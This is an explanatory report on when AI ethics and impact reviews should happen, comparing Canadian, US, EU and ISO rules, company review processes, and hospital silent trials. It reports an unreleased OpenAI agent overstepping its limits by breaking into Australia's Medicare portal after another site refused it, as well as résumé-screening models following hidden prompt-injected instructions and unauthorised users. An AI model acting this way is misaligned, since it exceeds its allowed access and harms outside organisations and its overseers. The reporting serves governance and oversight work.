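*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then gained access to Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics. When the prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

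The agent in OpenAI's Medicare breach was not a released product. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the incident and says it happened during "internal training and evaluation". An ethics review before launch would therefore have been too late. A panel that waited for test results would also have been too late, since test runs can themselves cause harm when the agent has access to the real internet.

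The review would have had to come before OpenAI connected the agent. Reviewers could have asked what the agent should do when a website refused it access, and who would notice if it kept trying. Tests on imitation websites might have shown whether it looked for another way in after a refusal. But reviewers could not have predicted which real website would have a weakness, or that it would belong to the Australian government.

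OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, and the company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that email.

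Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that, at the same hearing, Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and accepted that OpenAI should have told the agency much sooner. The company had wanted to establish more facts first, but has since concluded that it should notify people even when its information is incomplete. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day using AI models to search its records for more incidents. The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

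The particular breach was probably unforeseeable, but anyone who gives an agent a goal, an open internet connection and fewer safeguards than usual can expect that it might access something it shouldn't. The published timeline starts on the day of the breach and contains no earlier warning, so there is less reason than in Grok's case to think that managers knew of the problem and went ahead. But this wasn't the only lapse in monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two new ones that it rated "critical". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company took months to discover or disclose those two.

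The employer could make a smaller version of this mistake with its ranking tool. Suppose the team gives the tool a browser and a company email account for an afternoon to test whether it can check applicants' qualifications online. The tool might contact an applicant's current manager and reveal that the applicant is looking for another job. The review of that access would have to take place before the test, even if the launch were still a year away.

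## When do governments and standards require an assessment?

Most public rules on AI require an assessment before a system starts to affect people, but few specify how long before. Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess a system twice, first when design begins and again before the system goes into use.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government runs, has issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. About 97 federal institutions must follow it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The tax agency and the armed forces are exempt, and the directive doesn't apply to private companies.

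The directive would cover the ranking tool if a federal department used it. The guide's examples include a résumé-screening tool that chooses candidates for interview, and the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) added hiring to the directive's scope.

The department records its assessment in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce it. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, with up to 55 for the data, 52 for the system's impact, and only 15 for the algorithm. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

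The table combines the current score ranges and expert review rules with the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision about a person | Special approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
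| II. Moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III. High | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head |
| IV. Very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | A human | Treasury Board |

Staff training requirements also increase with each level. In the 2023 text, Level II requires only documentation of the system, Level III adds training courses, and Level IV requires the department to repeat the courses and verify that staff have completed them. A draft amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve systems at the two lower levels.

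The first assessment can easily put a system at too low a level. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. For a risk question, this means scoring an unknown risk as if it were low. Suppose the ranking tool scores 78 points at the design stage because the team can't yet answer several questions. That is 46% of the maximum, or Level II. Once the team has built the tool, the true answers raise the score to 90, or 53%. The tool is now at Level III, and the deputy head has to approve it.

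Mitigation can bring the level back down. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it subtracts 15% from the risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the ranking tool's score drops from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool returns to Level II, but with 61 the score stays at 90. A single point could therefore decide whether the deputy head has to approve the tool, although one point makes almost no difference to applicants.

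### From plans to test results

The first assessment takes place at the beginning of the design phase, and its results determine which safeguards the department must prepare. The second takes place before production, the directive's term for use that affects real people. Its purpose is to check that the answers match the system the team built.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives many questions one version for the design phase and another for implementation. At the design stage, the ranking tool's team would answer whether it will assess performance for people of different genders, ages, races and disabilities, and at the second assessment, whether it has done so. If it has, it must also report whether it found differences, whether they are justified and what it has done about them.

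Other questions change in the same way. One is whether the team has checked for proxies, information that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as a women's football club on a résumé. Another covers measures against bias during model development and testing, and the team must describe the metrics it used. A department can't properly answer "yes" to these questions without test results, so the second assessment depends on that evidence as well as on the project's phase.

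However, the department can answer "no" and still finish the assessment, but it must explain why it didn't test the system for different groups and describe any mitigations. The questionnaire also doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or a minimum sample size. The ranking tool's team could truthfully report that it had tested the tool for people with disabilities after trying 20 applications, far too few to detect most problems. The 2023 directive separately requires departments to develop processes for testing data and models for bias before launch, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

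In the second assessment, the department must also answer questions about the system's purpose again, including whether it considered an alternative without automation and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. By then, the money and work already put into the system may make it harder to answer honestly.

The directive does not set how long before production the second assessment must happen. A department could complete it as soon as the test suite works, or on the afternoon before launch. Either would comply, but only the first would leave time for a major repair.

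### Expert review before launch

From Level II upwards, expert review is required, which makes a last-minute assessment less likely. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests that departments allow one to three months for the review. It should start early enough for the department to fix any problems the experts find, but late enough for the experts to have enough information about the real system. The argument for the readiness framework's Level 7 ethics discussion is very similar.

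The experts first compare the answers in the department's assessment with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If the assessment needs an update, they should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. They then examine matters such as data quality, evidence of bias testing and whether the system works reliably in realistic conditions. They should have access to the model where possible, but they don't necessarily have to reproduce the department's results. Their report records the version of the model they reviewed, so a later reader can tell whether the department has since replaced it.

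A department would usually need both technical and ethical expertise to cover all this. The guide requires only one expert at Levels II and III but strongly recommends several. It also advises departments to choose outside experts, and lists previous work on the system or payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest.

The experts can't stop the project themselves. In their review, they separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department then writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister considers the review and the response before the system goes into use. The department can reject a recommendation, such as one to remove employment gaps from the ranking tool, if it explains why.

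The timing of these steps used to be less clear. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed peer review and the timing of the assessment's release among the directive's challenges and risks. The 2023 amendments then required departments to publish the assessment and either the peer review or a summary of it before launch. This gives outsiders a chance to object, though a department could publish both documents only a day before launch.

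### Pilots, updates and the public record

A pilot counts as production if its results contribute to decisions about real people. A department would need to finish the second assessment before letting recruiters in one region use the ranking tool for a month, but not before running a shadow test.

This boundary makes sense for systems that make decisions, because a score that nobody sees can't lead to anyone losing a job. It works less well for agents. A rule that exempts test environments would miss a case like OpenAI's Medicare breach unless another rule, such as one on security, covered the agent's internet access.

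After launch, departments must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Treasury Board Secretariat sets no standard interval. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall in Level III or IV. The 2024 draft would have given these reviews better evidence by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and occasions when staff overrode the system.

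Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), used models to sort visa applications for more than three years before it published an assessment. It began in 2018 with online visitor visa applications from China and India. IRCC's *Question Period Note* says the models also automatically approve part of some straightforward applications. In January 2022, the department updated both models and added a third for all other countries. It published a Level II assessment of the triage system on 21 January 2022, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a parliamentary question.

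The directive applies only to systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after April 2020, so the expansion to the rest of the world probably explains the timing of the assessment. Applicants from China and India had already been subject to the models for more than three years.

Departments only have to publish the final results of an assessment, which makes it difficult to follow changes from one version to the next. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning system for reducing the work of recalculating unemployment benefits. The document lists the project phase as "Implementation" and gives the department's answers at that phase, but it doesn't show which answers changed after the design phase.

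Modification dates in the public catalogue don't reliably show whether a department has redone an assessment. On the Open Government Portal, an assessment of vaccination checks in a border app, first released in October 2021, has a modification date of 21 November 2024. Two immigration assessments, released in 2022 and 2023, have modification dates of 22 November 2024. A change to the catalogue seems a more likely explanation than two departments happening to finish three reassessments within two days. If departments published both versions with the changes marked, the public could see whether the second assessment had corrected the first.

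Few assessments are available to compare. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department. One of the officials in charge of the process told her that the quality of the assessments had improved but still varied.

### Guidance that leaves the timing to the organisation

ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, has a clause on timing, but the whole document is guidance and the organisation chooses the dates. An employer could follow it by reviewing the ranking tool after every test run or once a year. ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI, is stricter. To be certified under it, an organisation must carry out impact assessments at planned intervals, which it sets itself, or when it proposes significant changes.

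The UK Ministry of Justice developed its ethics framework for AI and data science with the Alan Turing Institute. The framework divides the work by project stage, and teams using the deployment booklet revisit the answers they gave earlier. This is useful because they must compare their old expectations with the finished system instead of starting a new form. However, they do this only once they reach the deployment stage, when managers may already have promised a launch date.

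The US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit, published in November 2023, covers a project from the first proposal through development, testing and deployment to use, and includes repeated updates to the documentation along the way. Because testing is a separate stage, one update comes when the team has new results but hasn't yet deployed the system, which is a good time for an ethics review. But a team can update a document without asking anyone to reconsider the project, so the updates serve as reviews only if someone with authority reads them.

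### US federal agencies

Civilian federal agencies in the United States must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The ranking tool would very likely meet this definition if an agency relied on it to choose whom to interview.

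An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people, the costs and the results of an independent review. It also includes a schedule for reassessment. An official must accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

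Unlike Canada's rules, the memorandum doesn't require a separate assessment at the start of design. An agency could write its first assessment after testing, when it has good evidence but has already chosen the data and the prediction target. Later updates are periodic, so their timing depends more on the agency's calendar than on test results. An agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish each assessment.

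### The European Union

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also requires certain organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The organisation describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will supervise the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then notifies the regulator of the results, but doesn't have to wait for permission.

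The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recruitment software is high-risk under the Act, and a city council that used it to rank applicants would have to carry out this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

For similar uses, the council could rely on an earlier assessment, including one from the supplier. If the council considers, while using the tool, that any part of the assessment has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. Article 27 doesn't set a date for checking the assessment, so a council that never looked at how recruiters used the tool might not notice that its assessment was wrong.

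Test evidence matters more in the Act's duties for providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems. An employer that builds a ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life and, before putting the system into service, test it using metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The employer would therefore have to connect its risk work to tests, even though it does not have to complete a fundamental rights assessment.

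The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. An organisation that starts building a recruitment tool in late 2026 has about a year to plan its tests and assessments around the new date.

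The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. An ethics assessment can't make a banned product lawful, so a team should check for bans before it starts work.

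### Which rules depend on test evidence?

Canada's second assessment is the most clearly linked to test evidence, because its questions change from what the team will test to what it has tested. The Defense Department's toolkit has a similar link through its testing stage, but it is only guidance. The Ministry of Justice ties its revisit to deployment, and the US memorandum relies on periodic updates. Under the EU's Article 27, the organisation updates its assessment only if it notices that something has changed. ISO/IEC 42005 leaves the choice to the organisation.

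None of these rules requires an organisation to revisit its assessment after it has test results but before it sets a launch date. Canada's expert review comes closest, since a department that allows three months for it will probably have test results and some time to act on them. An organisation under any of the other rules could choose the same timing.

| Rule | First assessment | Mandatory revisit | Who can stop the project | What the public sees |
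|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Start of design | Before production, then on a schedule and when function or scope changes | Responsible officials; deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | Final assessment; from Level II, the expert review or a summary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation decides, with design as the recommended start | None; the standard recommends updates | Whoever the organisation authorises | Whatever the organisation chooses |
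| UK Ministry of Justice framework | Early project stages | No legal duty; teams revisit answers at deployment | The ministry's own managers | A separate transparency record for some tools |
| US Defense Department toolkit | Start of the project | No legal duty; teams update documents by stage | Officials responsible for the project | No duty to publish |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Before deployment | Periodic updates | Agency officials, who must stop non-compliant uses unless they have a waiver | Yearly inventory of AI uses |
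| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | When the organisation considers the information out of date | The organisation; regulators can act against unsafe systems | For most public authorities, a summary in an EU database |

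## When do companies and hospitals hold their reviews?

Most public rules leave the exact timing of a review to the organisation, so large companies and hospitals have written their own schedules. Companies usually tie reviews to a product's release, while hospitals are more likely to tie them to how much influence a system has over patients.

### Microsoft's assessments and release checks

Microsoft's internal rules for AI products are in its Responsible AI Standard. Under the published version (Microsoft, 2022), a team had to complete an impact assessment while it was still defining the product, and named reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. The team then had to update the assessment at least once a year, when it added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

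Teams also had to write release criteria. For fairness, these included any minimum level of performance for every group and the largest acceptable difference between groups. The ranking tool's team might have promised that recruiters would see at least 85% of qualified applicants from each group, with a gap of no more than five percentage points between groups. Missing a target did not automatically stop the release, but the team had to reconsider the design, document anything that justified the remaining gap, and publish information about it for customers. For human oversight, the team tested a near-release version. If the results fell short, the team and the reviewers agreed on a plan for managing the problem until the team could fix it.

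Microsoft's assessment template asks for planned release dates near the start, so a team that completes it before development writes down a planned launch date long before it has test results. The team can move a planned date more easily than an announced one, but reviewers still see a schedule when they begin.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), some requirements now apply to every product, and others apply only to particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. A new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies. Microsoft's teams must study the developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own planned use, and record why they are going ahead despite any remaining risk. An employer that bought its ranking tool could follow the same steps.

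Before releasing a generative AI product, staff answer a few factual questions, and software sends them the requirements that match its risk. Nearly 2,500 cases went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026. A project also needs a "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
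- restrict human rights

The ranking tool would qualify because it affects people's chances of a job. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of such uses. The Office then advises the product team and oversees the review. It handled more than 450 cases in the same 12 months, over 30% of which involved agents. These totals don't show how many releases changed or stopped because of the reviews.

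Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, a Sensitive Use review. Its specialists identified risks such as hidden instructions in a web page taking control of the agent. The product team tested for these risks and required users to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless they had already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access group in late March 2026 and more widely in June, so it had about two months to compare its tests with real use before the wider release.

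Test results also led Microsoft to change the safeguards on its image generator, MAI-Image-1. The team found that the model sometimes added children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of "people jumping on a trampoline". Before release, the team made the child-safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. A design review could have listed child safety as a concern, but the team needed generated images to find this problem.

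### Google's launch review

Google reviews models separately from the products that use them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI research company, approves model releases, while products go through central expert reviews and other forums. This makes sense because a safe model can still become part of a harmful product. If the employer built its ranking tool on a Google model, the tool would still need its own review, because the forum would have approved the model without seeing the tool.

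The evidence includes red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system misbehave, and tests against Google's content policies. One of Google's teams completed over 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025. Google also had outside evaluators assess its Gemini 3 model and gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to it.

Google describes responsible deployment as a process that runs from early research to monitoring after launch, "not a single event." Formal approval still comes before launch, and if the review forum first met in the final week, there would be little time to retrain the model.

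### An audit that reflects after testing

In 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which describes a five-stage method for companies to audit the AI systems they build. The last column shows how the stages apply to the ranking tool.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use, its possible social impact and the company's principles | Ask what "fair access to jobs" should mean for this tool |
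| Mapping | Identify the people involved, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Learn from recruiters that they rarely scroll past the second screen |
| Artifact collection | Gather documents about the data, the model and the design decisions | Discover that nobody recorded why one region's data is missing |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail and rate the risks | Add employment gaps to past applications |
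| Reflection | Compare the results with the original principles and plan repairs | Decide whether a fall of 35 places is acceptable |

Reflection comes after testing so that the auditors can compare how the system behaves with what the company expected. Those expectations are written down during scoping, before anyone knows the results. During reflection, the auditors decide which failures matter, finish the risk analysis, write a plan for reducing the risks and summarise the audit. They may also find that the scope was too narrow, for example because the tests revealed a problem for a group that nobody had mentioned.

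Raji and colleagues intended the audit to take place during development, so that the company could act on it before deployment. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders usually can't. But their employer may ignore them, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's biases. They demonstrate the method on invented examples, including a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The examples show how an audit would work, but they are not evidence that audits improve products.

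### Meta's automated reviews

Meta used to rely almost entirely on people to review the risks of new features. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements before launch. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams ask for advice, but no longer by default.

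Meta wanted to simplify decisions and let its experts concentrate on difficult cases. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the programme, also cites the workload. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), he writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check the systems.

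Other former employees were more worried. Zvika Krieger, once Meta's director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on both technology and society.

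In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) quotes a memo in which Protti credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases and experts were checking its accuracy. Protti gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviews have improved. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, even a 1% error rate would affect 270 projects.

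The new system also moves much of the review earlier. It scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code, when a missing privacy setting is easy to fix. But a decision based on a questionnaire has the same weakness as any design-stage assessment, because the software relies on the team's answers. The employer could still use software to fill in forms and find relevant laws, which would leave its panel more time for the test results.

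### Capability thresholds and system cards

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, base some release decisions on what a model can do. They define a level of capability that could cause severe harm without safeguards, such as being able to help someone attack a power grid, and test each new model for it. If a model reaches that level, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

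Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a newer one covers the ability to manipulate people systematically. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against these thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy. When developers release a model, they also publish a system card or model card that describes the model, its test results and its known risks.

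These thresholds cover only a few very severe harms. A threshold for cyberattacks would not have caught the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Because the company publishes the card when it releases the model, outside readers can criticise the decision but can't influence it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that frontier safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. Most existing AI standards were written when each system had a narrow purpose. An assessor of the ranking tool can start with its intended use and ask who might be harmed, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. An assessor could still list likely kinds of misuse, but most organisations don't yet do this systematically.

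### Models at work before their release

Many models do real work inside the company before the public can use them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, collects examples from the developers' own system cards. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the later part of its training, "with increasingly broad uptake". It also made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before release. Anthropic's Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to a company statement quoted by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier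 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

If a company uses a model internally before releasing it, a review timed to the public release comes after the first deployment. If OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4 only in the week before launch, the review would have been almost six months late for any risks from internal use. A developer can learn a lot about a model's faults by letting its own staff use it, so internal use isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. The danger depends mainly on what the model can access.

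Kwon and Casper explain that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Some versions will comply with any request, and some can read private code or start training runs. Staff may also change them continuously, so there may be no new version or release date to prompt a review. People outside the company can't complain about a system they don't know exists, but it can still harm them, as happened when an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal.

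Internal models can also influence their successors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty or compromised model could distort safety research, add weaknesses to code or corrupt the data used to train later models. Some thresholds cover a model's ability to do research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted by Pistillo, gives one as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. A developer would need to test for this ability before giving the model research work, because the model could speed up the developer's research even if it were never released.

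California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. A company could therefore make a major change in January and first mention it in the next quarterly summary. According to Pistillo, whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment was still unclear in May 2026.

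Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models do, how long they run without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest publishing benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Disclosure would help outsiders, but it usually comes after the model has started work. As in the Medicare case, preventing harm would require a check the model must pass before it first gets access to real code, data or websites.

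The employer has a simpler version of this problem. Only its own recruiters will use its ranking tool, so a policy that requires a review before public release would never apply. The employer should instead require the review before a score can first affect a real applicant.

### How hospitals increase exposure in steps

Hospitals take a more gradual approach. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (2022), by McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, divides the path to clinical use into three stages. Each stage raises different ethical questions, and the table gives examples.

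| Stage | What happens | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective testing | Researchers develop and test the model on old records | May they use the records without asking each patient? Whom do the records leave out? |
| Silent trial | The hospital runs a shadow test on current patients' data, hiding the output from the staff treating them | Does it work for all the groups this hospital treats? What if it detects something urgent? |
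| Supervised clinical use | Clinicians see the output as part of a study and remain responsible for decisions | Do patients know, and have they agreed? Does their care improve? When should the study stop? |

A silent trial can reveal data problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a stored record may list a blood test result under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory sent the result four hours later. A model tested on that record seems to make its prediction in time, but on a live ward it would have to wait for the result or predict without it. Staff can also use the trial to check whether the hospital's computers send the right data and whether predictions arrive early enough to be useful.

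*The silent trial – the bridge between bench-to-bedside clinical AI applications* (2022), by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. In the original tests on old records, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, it scored 0.50. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the share of blockages on each side of the body and the image format had all changed. After they dealt with these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent-trial datasets. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have received predictions no better than guesses.

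Urgent findings are difficult to handle because the trial works only if the model's output stays hidden from the doctors. If the model flags a dangerous condition that they seem to have missed, telling them could save the patient, but it would also mean acting on a model that nobody has shown to be reliable. The hospital should decide what to do before the trial starts. For example, it could ask a clinician outside the patient's care team to check the most serious alerts.

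A silent trial can't show what happens when clinicians act on the output, because they never see it. Suppose an alarm predicts which patients will go into septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the silent trial, it flags 100 patients, and 40 of them go into shock. The hospital then lets doctors see the alarm. If they treat flagged patients early and prevent half of those cases, only 20 of the next 100 flagged will go into shock. The alarm will seem less accurate, with 20% of its warnings coming true instead of 40%, even though it is helping patients. If the staff are tired of false alarms and ignore it, the figure will stay at 40% and nobody will benefit.

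A silent trial in the Thai eye clinics would have had a similar limit. It could have revealed the rejected photographs and slow connections. But no patient would have had to travel to a hospital because of a rejected photograph, so the researchers would not have seen nurses discouraging people from taking part.

Hospitals don't always learn as much as they could from the silent stage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, examined 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the model's predictions against what clinicians on site had found, and there was less discussion of how staff would work with the system. Researchers can study some of this interaction without revealing live predictions, for instance by showing clinicians the screen with invented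 patients and asking what they would do.

The employer could follow the same sequence. After testing the ranking tool on past applications, it could run the tool on two months of live applications without showing recruiters the scores. The ethics panel would then review the results and decide whether to show the scores to recruiters in one region. If the employer waited for the regional results before setting a date for the full launch, the panel could ask for changes without delaying a scheduled launch.

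## What makes a completed review out of date?

Suppose the employer now runs its ranking tool on a supplier's language model, and the ethics panel approved the tool in March for shop and warehouse jobs. By October, the supplier has replaced the model, and an engineer has reworded the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each application. Recruiters now see a "recommended" badge instead of a score. Store managers also have logins, and one uses the tool to decide which of his staff to promote. Nobody has reviewed this version of the product, although it still has the same name.

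An approval applies only to the combination of model, prompt, data, interface, permissions, users and purpose that the panel examined. The project cards in the readiness-level framework already record versions of the code, model and data. To notice when an approval no longer applies, the employer would also have to record the prompt, what recruiters see, who may change the rules, whom the tool scores and what happens to people who score near the bottom.

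Distribution shift, for example after a wave of factory closures, can also make a review out of date even if the configuration stays the same. A trigger is an event or change, inside or outside the configuration, that requires the employer to reopen the assessment.

### The same résumés in different configurations

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb reported how much a configuration affects hiring decisions. They generated a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, that met exactly the required qualifications. Following Castleman and colleagues, they made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Experts who compared pairs of these résumés agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time.

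Four open-weight models each judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. The researchers also varied the form of the answer, asking a model to shortlist or reject an applicant, rate one from 1 to 5, score one from 0 to 100, check each qualification separately, choose between two applicants, or rank four.

The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's judgement became less favourable after a résumé lost three required qualifications. Ideally, every figure would be 14.

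| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

A panel that approved Nemotron's scores would have good evidence that the scores change when qualifications are missing. That evidence would no longer apply if a designer then replaced the score with a shortlist-or-reject decision, even though the model was the same.

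Changing the model causes a different problem. The researchers found that the score that best separated each model's own shortlisted and rejected résumés was 73 for DeepSeek and 53 for MiniMax. Suppose an employer set its cut-off at 73 while using DeepSeek, then switched to MiniMax without changing the cut-off. MiniMax gave the software engineer's résumé an average score of 72, so an applicant who met every requirement would usually miss the shortlist.

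All four models also picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. The researchers found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames. In a parallel test of names associated with different ethnic groups and genders, Nemotron produced 29 significant differences and the other three models produced none.

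In the same audit, the models complied about 65% of the time when an unauthorised user told them to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. Adding rules about who could change what reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the system's instructions reduced it further. But a defence that works with one model may fail with another. A warning to treat the résumé only as evidence stopped GPT-OSS from following instructions hidden in it, while Nemotron still followed them when the researchers used both a warning and marking.

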